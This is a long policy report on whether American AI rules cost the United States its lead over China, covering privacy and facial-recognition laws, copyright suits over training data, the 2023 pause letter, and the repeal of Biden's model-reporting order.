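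The AI+ Initiative, announced in 2024, aims to put AI to use in industry, science and public services. The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) reports a target of integrating AI into 90% of the economy by 2030. The official text refers more narrowly to the adoption of smart devices, AI agents and similar applications. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence.

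China's 15th Five-Year Plan, adopted in March 2026, includes the aim to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence", as translated in ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. The clause takes up less than half a sentence in 140 pages, according to the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. In the same plan, Beijing promises "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI, quantum technology and other fields, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). Beijing plainly wants to lead in technology, but the plan gives little reason to think that its goal is to be first to AGI.

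Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks Chinese leaders see AI as a tool and ask what it can do for their economic and political goals in the next five years. He told Thompson that AI is still "far and away the technology they care the most about."

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution believes Chinese developers are racing, but towards efficiency, wide adoption and robotics. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that spreading AI through the economy suits a country with strong industry and plenty of specialised data. Scarcity is part of both explanations. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Chan said export controls, weaker domestic chips and a lack of capital had pushed Chinese companies to look for savings in algorithms and engineering. Some of the apparent restraint might disappear if chips became plentiful.

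How Beijing has used its resources is better evidence of its aims than its choice of words. Transformer reports no concerted move to centralise control of the country's compute, which a state AGI project would need. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) likewise found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. In the United States, a congressional commission explicitly recommended a Manhattan Project in 2024, as Rendall and colleagues note. A secret Chinese programme is possible, but it would have to take many chips from companies that are already short of them.

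Those companies are less restrained than the government. According to a leaked transcript that Thompson cites, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that the company was devoted to building AGI. Zhipu's leaders have declared the same ambition. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a starting point and superintelligence the eventual goal. Chinese researchers are also publishing more on AI that could direct its own improvement. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, who admits to being an outlier, concludes that Chinese companies are more serious about AGI than most people believe. He says they expect to follow quickly and to borrow American solutions to the problems of controlling and securing AI.

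A lack of money limits these ambitions, at least at Zhipu, which had raised about $2 billion according to Transformer, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The goal may also be different, since the Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose AI" and several prominent Chinese scientists think AGI will require robots that learn from the physical world.

Some analysts think the government also has AGI ambitions. Johnson (2025) argues that an early speech by Xi on AI "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used." The speech called AI a key strategic lever in global competition, but a leader who mainly wanted to automate factories could have said the same.

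A country can pursue military AI without pursuing AGI. China's five-year plan prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, including autonomous systems, according to Janes, a defence publisher. China's civilian AI rules do not cover its armed forces, as Mammoth Times' *United States and China are taking opposite approaches to AI* points out. But Paul Triolo argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian and have few or no military links. That may be true of their business, but many of them publish their models' weights, which the Chinese army can download.

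This evidence shows no state race to AGI, but several Chinese companies are trying to build it with less compute than their American rivals. Their efforts are enough to close a gap of some months. The government's aims matter more for judging whether losing would be a catastrophe and whether Beijing would agree to a joint limit. Those aims could change. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, said in December 2025 that China did not seem "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is near and decisive, and worried about what it might do if it became convinced.

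### How China has answered the race argument

Chinese officials usually describe American talk of an AI race as an obstacle to safety. On September 14, 2026, after Dario Amodei had called for a slowdown that would preserve America's lead, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition." The state newspaper Global Times quoted Xin Qiang, a scholar at Fudan University, who said that AI governance should not become a tool for locking in existing advantages (both remarks appear in Chen Qingrui, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, 2026). In November, according to Sina, Wang Ruomeng, an official of China's economic planning agency, called AI safety a problem that no company or country could solve alone.

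These statements serve China's interests, since the country that is behind gains most from a norm against protecting a lead. China's security establishment also treats American AI as a threat. The day before Guo spoke, the minister of state security wrote that advanced American models could endanger critical infrastructure. He concluded that China needed stronger AI security, whereas Sacks had used Chinese progress to justify removing a rule.

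There is some evidence, though only from a single remark, that American race language has made things harder for Chinese advocates of safety rules. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". An unnamed Chinese participant said that this made it very hard for people in China who were arguing for guardrails.

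*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) gives broader evidence of distrust. In September 2026 a DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, wrote that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and most online responses were supportive. Commenters dismissed Amodei's warnings about AI as alarmism. Zhang thinks that the Chinese technologists who know the American AI community best are coming to believe that it is motivated only by hostility to China. Liu also made a race argument, that slowing down would achieve nothing because other companies would carry on: "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too."

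Engineers are unlikely to act on a safety warning if they think it is a trade tactic. But Chinese regulators kept adding rules throughout 2025 and 2026, so this suspicion appears so far to have damaged trust rather than weakened China's rules. The clearest case of China softening an AI rule is still from 2023, when the pressure came from Chinese industry.

### How the constraints compare

In January 2025 a Chinese company, unlike an American one, needed official approval to offer the public a chatbot, so the claim that China had no rules was wrong. But China had no binding equivalent of the order that Trump revoked, which concerned safety tests of the largest models, so Sacks was right on that narrower point that China was not doing the same.

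Most of China's binding AI rules address different dangers from the American rules under discussion, so it is a mistake to assume that a Chinese rule matches an American one. The headline of Eco-Business' *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* adds that "China already has them", but China appears to have nothing in force like California's requirement, which began in January 2026, that large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk.

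Whether a Chinese rule is relevant depends on which part of the race argument is being assessed. A political review delays a chatbot just as a safety review would, so any estimate of how much regulation slows Chinese companies should include it. But it does almost nothing to stop a model from helping with a cyberattack or escaping control, so it gives little reassurance to someone who wants both countries to take precautions.

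In November 2026, Chinese officials said they were preparing laws on data, computing power and algorithms, along with safety standards covering AI systems from development to use. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba among the companies likely to be covered. The reports did not include the text of the rules or a starting date.

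## Limits on data: privacy, facial recognition and copyright

Before China's privacy law took effect in November 2021, many people in the American technology industry thought China's weak privacy protection gave it an advantage in AI. They reasoned that because AI systems learn from data, the country that let companies collect the most data would build the best systems. On this view, a strict American privacy law would help China.

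### Zuckerberg's warning about facial recognition

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, made a version of this argument on April 10, 2018. Senators had called him to testify about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. Senator Orrin Hatch asked him which new laws would help and which would not. According to the official Senate transcript, Zuckerberg wanted companies to explain simply what they do with data and to give users complete control of it. Using facial recognition as an example, he said companies should obtain special consent for it, but Americans still had to be able to innovate, "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors."

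VentureBeat reported Zuckerberg's remarks as a warning that a crackdown on facial recognition could stifle innovation. His remarks were milder than that, since he endorsed a consent rule and named no bill that he opposed. A few minutes later, Maria Cantwell asked him whether European rules should apply in the United States. The European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, was due to take effect the next month. Zuckerberg promised to offer its required consent and controls worldwide, "regardless of what the regulatory outcome is." That promise makes it very unlikely that he believed asking for consent would give China the lead.

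Several limits on facial recognition and personal data were in force or under discussion in those years:

| Measure | What it required or proposed | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois biometric privacy law (2008) | Written consent before a company collects a face scan | In force; individuals can sue |
| CONSENT Act (Senate, April 2018) | Opt-in consent for using sensitive personal data | Never became law |
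| California Consumer Privacy Act (June 2018) | Rights to see and delete data and to stop its sale | In force since January 2020 |
| Commercial Facial Recognition Privacy Act (Senate, March 2019) | Consent before companies collect or share face data | Never became law |
| San Francisco ordinance (May 2019) | Ban on facial recognition by city agencies | Adopted |
| Facial recognition moratorium (Congress, 2020 and 2021) | Halt to use by federal agencies | Never became law |
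| American Data Privacy and Protection Act (House, 2022) | Limits on the data companies may collect | Passed committee 53–2, no floor vote |

The main obstacle to a federal privacy law was disagreement in Congress over whether it should override state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue, rather than concern about competition with China.

Illinois is the best test of Zuckerberg's warning because its law had real penalties. Six days after he testified, a federal judge allowed Illinois users to sue Facebook as a group over the feature that suggested names for people in photos. Facebook settled for $650 million. In November 2021 it shut the system down and deleted the face data of more than a billion people, citing public concern and unclear rules. In 2024 its parent company, Meta, paid Texas $1.4 billion over similar claims. These laws helped push a large American company out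 of one use of facial recognition, but that use was photo tagging, and Meta still became one of the leading developers of language models.

### Kai-Fu Lee's claim about Chinese data

Kai-Fu Lee did more than anyone to popularise the idea that China had an advantage in data. He told a conference in Beijing in September 2018 that "if data were petroleum", China would be Saudi Arabia (Gao and Wu, *China Is to Data What Saudi Arabia Is to Oil*, 2018). According to a summary of his book in Fortune (2018), he believed that the big discoveries were over, so access to vast quantities of data now mattered most. His favourite example was mobile payments. Tencent and Alibaba had over a hundred times as much payment data as PayPal, according to the China-Britain Business Council.

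In a talk described in NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *Why China could win the ‘AI superpowers’ war against the US*, Lee also predicted that China's business AI could become more sophisticated than America's in as little as two years.

He had a financial interest in the subject, since his venture capital firm was an early backer of Megvii, a Chinese facial recognition company. He described an advantage but did not call for Western countries to drop their privacy rules. He also expected China to adopt a weaker version of the GDPR, which it did three years later. It was mostly other people who turned his claim into a race argument.

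### What the National Security Commission concluded

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018. Its 15 members came from industry, government and academia, according to FedScoop's *China’s lead on some aspects of AI doesn’t mean it’s ahead ‘overall’*. Eric Schmidt, whose forecasts about China appear earlier in this report, chaired the commission.

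In May 2019 the Commission saw a set of slides, *Chinese Tech Landscape Overview* (2019), that argued in detail that China had a data advantage. The presenter argued that Americans still invent most new technology but that China adopts it faster, and that mass use then pays for improvements. The Chinese police were the first big customer for facial recognition and also had the data, including a national database said to hold over a billion faces. The presenter thought this could let China "leap ahead" in image recognition, and described American medical AI, by contrast, as "mired" in privacy compliance and regulatory approval. According to one slide, though, most cutting-edge research still happened in the West.

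NSCAI did not adopt this view. In its November 2019 interim report, it wrote that the advantages of a larger data pool "may be overstated." It expected extra data to matter less as algorithms improved and developers learned to generate artificial data. It added that data helps only with related tasks, so records of Chinese shoppers mainly help a company understand Chinese shoppers. It made an exception for fields such as genomics, where very large collections can be a real benefit. Its advice was to acknowledge authoritarian states' advantages but not to "overstate or seek to replicate" them.

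The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group that was suing the Commission over its secrecy, objected that the Commission had criticised Europe's "privacy-first approach" and called the GDPR an obstacle to common privacy standards. EPIC quoted the criticism in *Report Raises New Concerns About Privacy Safeguards for US AI Deployment*.

By January 2021 the Commission was more worried about China. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. Yet the Commission's main remedies were White House leadership and a large investment, according to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021). On privacy, it wanted more protection from the government. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) lists a recommendation that Congress require the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security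 and the intelligence agencies to assess the risks of their AI systems. EPIC's *AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards, But No Binding Limits* (2021) criticized the lack of binding limits, since the Commission proposed only a task force to consider legal restrictions.

One of the commissioners, Jason Matheny, ran the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. He said in remarks that CSET republished that data is not "a general-purpose resource". Another CSET article used the race with China to argue for regulation, urging Washington to restrict the trade in personal data both to protect Americans' privacy and to "deny China a strategic asset." Fear of China led Congress to do part of this in 2024, when it barred data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China and other adversaries.

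### Where the data claim held up

The claim was right about facial recognition. Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022) describes a study of about 1,000 Chinese companies that supplied facial recognition to local police. To separate the value of the data from the value of the money, the economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared companies whose contracts covered police districts that had many cameras with companies whose districts had few. The companies with more data went on to develop more commercial products. This supports the mechanism in the 2019 slides, though the economists counted products and did not measure their quality.

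In November 2018, Chinese developers also took most of the top places in the US standards agency's accuracy test for judging whether two photos show the same person. Microsoft was among the leaders in a harder test, picking one person out of a database of millions. Two Chinese companies, Hikvision and Dahua, hold roughly 34% of the world market for surveillance cameras, according to USAGM's *China’s AI surveillance tightens control and threatens global freedom, report warns*.

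But American privacy law may not explain much of China's lead. In 2021 Clearview AI, a New York company that had copied billions of photos from websites without permission, ranked among the ten most accurate developers in the same agency's tests. Most of the United States had no law that clearly prohibited the copying.

### The data that language models needed

Large language models learn mainly from text, so payment records and camera footage were of no use for training them. About 60% of the training mix for OpenAI's GPT-3 came from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and the rest came from other web pages, books and Wikipedia.

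China's huge population did not help its AI developers much either. About 5% of Common Crawl is in Chinese and over 40% is in English, and much Chinese writing is in apps that web crawlers cannot reach. Chinese developers could download the English text as easily as Americans. Half of the training text for GLM-130B, the first Chinese model to match GPT-3, was in English.

American companies led once language models arrived, and since 2023 their lead has averaged 7 months. Lee's forecast of two years was therefore wrong for language models, and nobody made a comparable measurement for business AI. In 2023 his own company, 01.AI, released a model that used the design of Meta's Llama.

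China's strength in facial recognition did not carry over to language models. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, which have built many of the best Chinese language models, did not start as facial recognition companies. American sanctions on the facial recognition companies SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu from October 2019 may be part of the reason, but those companies also had the wrong data for building language models. In *Think China's data is an unbeatable AI advantage?*, Meng had already reported an analysis that found quantity was only one of five things that make data valuable, and that China trailed the United States in some of the others.

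The idea may still apply to some kinds of AI. China does well in video generation, and two of the main Chinese developers, ByteDance and Kuaishou, run giant video apps. But Google owns YouTube, so access to video alone cannot explain a Chinese lead. American officials also remain concerned about Chinese data policy. In April 2026 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, held a hearing on China's efforts to collect data abroad, though the hearing was mostly about espionage.

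### OpenAI and Google take the argument to copyright

By 2025 the dispute over data had moved from privacy to books and journalism, because much of the best training text is under copyright. American developers had trained on such works without permission, and dozens of authors and publishers had sued. The developers relied on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh four factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original.

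In its March 2025 response to a White House request for ideas for a national AI plan, OpenAI wrote that if Chinese developers had "unfettered access to data" and Americans lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over." It called fair use a matter of national security and described the American lead as "not wide" and narrowing. That description of the lead was fair, since DeepSeek had released R1 not long before.

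Google sent its own submission the same day. It asked for fair use and similar exceptions so that developers could avoid "highly unpredictable, imbalanced, and lengthy negotiations" with the owners of data. Google also warned that American leadership in AI was not assured, but it did not claim that copyright alone would decide the race.

OpenAI's statement was wrong about Chinese law but closer to the truth about what Chinese developers do in practice. China's 2023 measures on generative AI forbid developers to infringe intellectual property when they train models, and Chinese courts have held AI services liable for producing images of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. But DeepSeek reported in a 2024 paper that it had trained a model on about a million e-books from Anna's Archive, a pirate library. American companies had used pirate libraries too, so this gave DeepSeek no head start.

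OpenAI also left out the option of paying for access, although it had already signed licences with News Corp, the *Financial Times* and other publishers. Licensing everything would be expensive. In 2024 HarperCollins arranged for an AI company to pay $5,000 per book for three years' use, half of it to the author. At that price, half a million books would cost $2.5 billion and seven million would cost $35 billion. OpenAI's argument is strongest when it is about money rather than access, because a Chinese company that ignored copyright would pay none of this.

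### The replies, and Trump's answer

More than 400 actors, directors and musicians, including Ben Stiller and Paul McCartney, replied in an open letter that American leadership in AI "must not come at the expense of our essential creative industries." They added that arts and entertainment supported over 2.3 million American jobs. The Authors Guild and the Association of American Publishers argued that a market for licences already existed and that some of the world's richest companies could afford to buy them.

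The US Copyright Office published its analysis in May 2025. It expected some training to count as fair use but concluded that using vast numbers of works commercially to produce competing material "goes beyond established fair use boundaries", especially when the developer obtained the works illegally. On the AI race, the Office said the best way to further American leadership was to support both the technology and creative industries, and it recommended letting the licensing market develop without government intervention. The next day the Trump administration dismissed the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, who challenged the dismissal in court.

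Trump took the companies' side in a speech on July 23, 2025, the day the White House published its AI Action Plan. He said that paying for every article and book was "not doable" for a successful AI programme, and that "China's not doing it." OpenAI had proposed almost the same race argument. But the Action Plan did not mention copyright, and Trump's remarks did not change the law, so the decision was left to judges.

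### What the courts decided

Two federal judges in California had ruled a month earlier, within two days of each other. China plays no part in either judge's reasoning.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use because Anthropic used them to produce something very different. He also allowed Anthropic to buy printed books, cut off the bindings and scan the pages. But Anthropic had earlier downloaded over seven million pirated copies to keep as a permanent library, which he ruled was not fair use.

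His distinction matters for the race argument because it left developers a cheap and legal way to get the same text. Assuming a round $30 to buy and scan each book, seven million books would cost $210 million, less than 1% of the $35 billion that licences would cost at the HarperCollins price.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but only because the authors had presented too little evidence of harm to their sales. He thought that training without permission would be illegal in many other cases, since a model can flood the market with competing books. Meta had argued that a ruling against it would harm the public interest. Chhabria called the idea that such rulings would stop the technology "ridiculous." He wrote that if the works were as necessary as the companies claimed, the companies would find a way to pay for them.

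The race argument reached the courts in the Anthropic case. After Alsup allowed authors to sue as a group over the pirated copies, the Consumer Technology Association and another trade body told an appeals court that the decision threatened "America's global technological competitiveness." They had some reason to worry, because the law allows up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement and the case covered about 480,000 works. Damages could in theory have passed $70 billion.

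The appeals court never had to decide, because the two sides disclosed in August 2025 that they had settled. Under terms made public on September 5, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work, and to destroy the pirated files. It did not have to withdraw or retrain any model. The effect on the company was small. The payment, which could be spread over two years, equalled about 12% of the $13 billion that Anthropic had announced raising on September 2, at a valuation of $183 billion. Nobody can tell what else Anthropic would have done with the money, but the company stayed at the frontier after the settlement, and in November 2026 its Claude Fable 5.2 was at the top of Artificial Analysis's ranking.

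On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit became the first appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training. It held that ROSS Intelligence had no fair use defence for training a legal search tool on case summaries from Westlaw, its competitor. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that the court distinguished this tool from generative AI. The decision depended on the kind of product ROSS had built, so an argument about China had little relevance. ROSS had closed in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit. A copyright claim can therefore put a small American company out of business, while the companies that warn about China are mostly large and can afford to settle.

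### The British dispute over text and data mining

Britain had a similar argument over text and data mining, which means copying works so that software can analyse them. British law has allowed this without permission only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed to let AI companies do it commercially unless the copyright owner opted out. It said it was worried that developers would otherwise train their models in countries with looser rules, such as the United States.

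Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister who had recently left a senior job at Meta, said in May 2025 that requiring companies to ask permission before using copyrighted works would "basically kill the AI industry in this country overnight" if Britain alone did it. The film-maker Beeban Kidron led a revolt in the House of Lords, which voted several times to make developers disclose the works they used. The House of Commons removed the requirement each time, and the bill became law without it in June 2025.

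The government did not get its exception either. Only 3% of respondents to its consultation supported the proposal, and in March 2026 it announced that it no longer had a preferred option. Ministers had accepted a race argument, then backed away from it under pressure from the creative industries.

Britain's strict rule may also have constrained developers less than either side supposed. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, a London company, for training an image generator on its pictures. Getty dropped that part of its claim during the trial in 2025 because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. This supports the government's worry that training moves abroad, but it also means that a company could train its models abroad without moving its headquarters from London.

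### Whether any limit changed who was ahead

Privacy rules have measurable drawbacks. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer et al., 2024) found that after the GDPR took effect, European companies stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than comparable American ones. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half. But both papers study ordinary businesses or apps, not frontier models, and neither compares the United States with China.

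No published study shows that a privacy law widened or narrowed the gap between American and Chinese AI. China led in facial recognition while Illinois's privacy law was in force, but Chinese police demand for the technology was also enormous at the time. China's privacy law came into force a year before ChatGPT's release, and nobody has measured whether it slowed Chinese developers.

What OpenAI warned about on copyright has not happened. No American court has imposed a general ban on training on copyrighted works, and the main suits against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November 2026, according to the Authors Alliance. Permissive law has not been enough to put a country ahead. Japan has allowed commercial training on copyrighted works with few restrictions since 2019 but has not produced a frontier model.

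*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest thing to an experiment. The researchers collected eight terabytes of text that was out of copyright or openly licensed by its owners, and trained a seven-billion-parameter model only on this text. The model performed about as well as Meta's models of the same size from 2023, which were trained on unlicensed text with a similar amount of compute. That suggests a small model can do without unlicensed books and lose little performance. The model fell well short of Alibaba's newer Qwen3 model of similar size, but Alibaba used about 18 times as much training text, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to copyright. Nobody has published the same test for a frontier model.

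## The 2023 pause letter and the US reporting rules repealed in 2025

In March 2023 the dispute moved from what data AI companies could use to whether they should train stronger models at all. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Under its proposal, the pause would be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and governments would impose it if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit.

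The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4." The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested a limit on training compute. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, so the limit would have been near that figure. Companies could have kept selling existing models and training smaller ones.

More than 1,000 people signed the letter within days, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Musk had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter appeared, so he stood to gain if the leading AI companies paused.

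### The replies about China

The Center for Data Innovation, whose backers include Google and Cisco, warned against "hitting pause on the technology, and allowing China to gain an advantage" (ITIF, *Elon Musk and Over 1,100 Others Say AI Race Is ‘Dangerous’*, 2023). The investor Bill Ackman wrote that a shutdown "gives the bad guys six more months to catch up" (Fox Business, *AI pause gives 'bad guys' time to catch up, Bill Ackman says*). Eric Schmidt said a pause would "simply benefit China" (Prakash, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*, 2023). He instead wanted the industry to discuss "appropriate guardrails" as soon as possible, according to the South China Morning Post.

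Senator Mike Rounds, the top Republican on the Senate's AI caucus, made the most specific prediction, saying in Fox News' *Elon Musk, tech leaders call for major halt to AI systems* that a pause could leave the United States at a "six months to a year disadvantage". He objected to a pause without evidence that China would pause too. The same article quotes JD Vance, then a senator, who was inclined to agree with the signatories because they "know what they're talking about."

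Rounds raised the question again on April 19 at the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). All three witnesses opposed a pause. Jason Matheny, by then head of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, thought a verifiable international agreement would be "close to impossible" and doubted that anyone knew how to use the time a pause would provide. Shyam Sankar of Palantir, which sells software to the military, asked what would be different in "five months and 29 days", apart from an adversary having gained an advantage. Josh Lospinoso, who ran a defence technology company, expected adversaries to continue their AI work during a pause.

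None of the three opposed regulation as such. Matheny even used the race with China to argue for a pause, saying that American laboratories needed to improve their security before China stole their models. He also proposed that the government use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large training runs and computing clusters, which President Biden did in almost exactly that form six months later.

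Congress never seriously considered a moratorium. Fox News reported after the hearing that Washington had largely ignored the idea, for many of the reasons the witnesses gave. In September, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that development was "still charging ahead", although the letter had helped make deep fears about AI respectable.

### Whether China would have caught up

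The proposed six-month pause would have ended in September 2023. No American company released a model clearly better than GPT-4 in that time, and Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5. The best released American model therefore barely improved during those months, and Chinese developers still did not match it.

Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, claimed otherwise in October, when he presented Ernie 4.0 and called it "not inferior in any respect to GPT-4" (Fortune (2023)). Alibaba was more modest about Qwen-72B, one of the best Chinese open-weight models of that November. By its own figures, the model beat the older GPT-3.5 on seven of ten tests but trailed GPT-4 on most of them. Stanford HAI (2025), which publishes the AI Index, compared the best models of the two countries at the end of that year and the next:

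| Benchmark | American lead, end of 2023 | American lead, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 17.5 points | 0.3 points |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 13.5 points | 8.1 points |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 24.3 points | 1.6 points |
| HumanEval (programming) | 31.6 points | 3.7 points |

These results contradict the idea that China was about to catch up with the United States in 2023. A six-month pause would have put the United States six months behind only if the two countries had been level when it began. Rounds may have meant just that the United States would lose six months of its lead, which is a more reasonable claim.

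But the comparison is only a partial test, because American companies kept working. Google spent part of that summer on Gemini, which it announced in December. A real pause would have delayed the models of 2024 more than those of 2023, and Chinese companies might have kept going. Under the formula in the first section, a complete six-month stop shortens the leader's lead by six months if the rival copies nothing, and by three months if half of the rival's progress comes from copying.

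Since the gap has varied between 4 and 14 months, the United States would probably have kept its lead through most of 2024. It might have lost it in January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 was only one to four months behind. But DeepSeek built R1 after OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked, so if OpenAI's o1 had come out six months later, R1 might have been delayed too.

The organisers answered that six months was "not long enough for others to 'catch-up.'" They were probably right for 2023. But their proposal would have helped the followers even if every laboratory had obeyed it. Chinese developers were all below GPT-4's level, so the limit would have stopped the leaders while everyone else kept advancing towards it. Schmidt's claim that a pause would benefit China is therefore plausible, although he did not estimate how large the benefit would be or what the safety work might have been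 worth.

### What Biden's order required of developers

Biden signed his executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. The part that mattered most to developers required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A lower threshold of 10²³ applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies also had to report any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly 50,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, depending on the precision of the arithmetic.

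For a model above the threshold, the company had to report:

- its training plans and how it protected the work from intruders
- who held the model's weights and how the company guarded them against theft
- the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous, and what it had done about them

Until the government issued guidance on red-teaming, the order specifically required companies to report test results on a few dangers, including a model's ability to help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, and copy itself.

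The order did not require models to pass any safety test, and it required no licence or waiting period, so a company could report an alarming result and still release the model. The largest developers had already promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their models before release, so the order mainly added a duty to report the results to the government.

The reporting rules relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president collect information about industries important to national defence. Republicans in Congress objected that Biden was stretching a law meant for emergencies, and a House subcommittee held a hearing in March 2024 titled "White House Overreach on AI". This objection is separate from the race argument, since someone could think the reporting was harmless but that Congress should have been the one to require it.

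### Who objected, and what compliance cost

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta, called the order a "red tape wishlist" on the day Biden signed it and warned that it endangered America's standing as the world's leading innovator. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order because it "hinders AI Innovation" and imposed left-wing ideas. Its sentence on the order does not mention China.

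In January 2025, the White House gave a reason closer to the race argument. It said the order's requirements were "unnecessarily burdensome" and threatened "American technological leadership," according to a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*. The statement gave no figure for the burden.

The best available estimate of how much work the reporting rule would require comes from the Commerce Department, which proposed a permanent version of it in September 2024. Companies would have reported every quarter and answered follow-up questions within 30 days. The department expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies and to take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or eight weeks of one person's work.

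For a company with 2,000 employees, 333 hours is less than 0.01% of a year's working time. If the company slowed down in proportion, it would have lost about an hour of progress over the fifteen months the order lasted. Agencies often underestimate paperwork, and this estimate leaves out harms that are harder to count, such as the risk that a government database leaks a company's plans. Even if the true burden were a hundred times larger, the company would have lost about four days.

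No American laboratory is known to have delayed a model because of the reporting rules. This agrees with what Navigating AI Risks predicted in the spring of 2023, that reporting requirements would have "a minimal impact on the pace of research and development."

The threshold, 10²⁶ operations, was also very high. Training GPT-4 had taken about a fifth of that, and Epoch AI roughly estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, took about a quarter. xAI's Grok 3, with an estimated 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations, was the first widely used model that clearly exceeded the threshold, and xAI released it in February 2025, after the order was repealed. Companies also had to report plans to train models above the threshold, so the rules applied to some laboratories before then. But even in 2026 Anthropic trained most of its new models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to its chief science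 officer, Jared Kaplan.

### January 2025

Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, a few hours after he took office. The Lexington Institute's *Trump Cleans Up AI Policy to Beat China* describes this as fulfilling a campaign pledge. He revoked it in a document that cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. In its opening paragraphs, he complained about diversity programmes, the border and climate policy but gave no reason specific to AI.

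DeepSeek released R1 the same day. In a new order on January 23, Trump told officials to undo any agency actions under Biden's order that stood in the way of American AI dominance, and to write a plan within 180 days.

US stocks lost over $1 trillion on Monday, January 27, as investors reacted to DeepSeek, according to *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (Meyer, 2025). Trump called the company's rise a "wake-up call for our industries." David Sacks claimed in a post that DeepSeek's R1 vindicated the repeal.

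The next day Sacks said the American lead was three to six months and described R1 as comparable to a model OpenAI had released about four months earlier (Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*). This was a fair account of the gap, but it fit oddly with his post because it meant American companies had reached R1's level first, while the order was in force.

Others drew different conclusions from R1. Alexandr Wang thought it showed that the United States should race faster, but he also argued for a constraint, saying the country should "tighten export controls on chips". Trump said no when asked whether DeepSeek was a threat to national security, and called it "a very good development" because it would make AI cheaper (Internet Governance Project (2025)).

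### Whether R1 showed that the order slowed anyone

R1 showed that a Chinese company had advanced quickly, but Sacks offered no evidence that Biden's order had held American companies back, such as a postponed training run or engineers moved from research to compliance.

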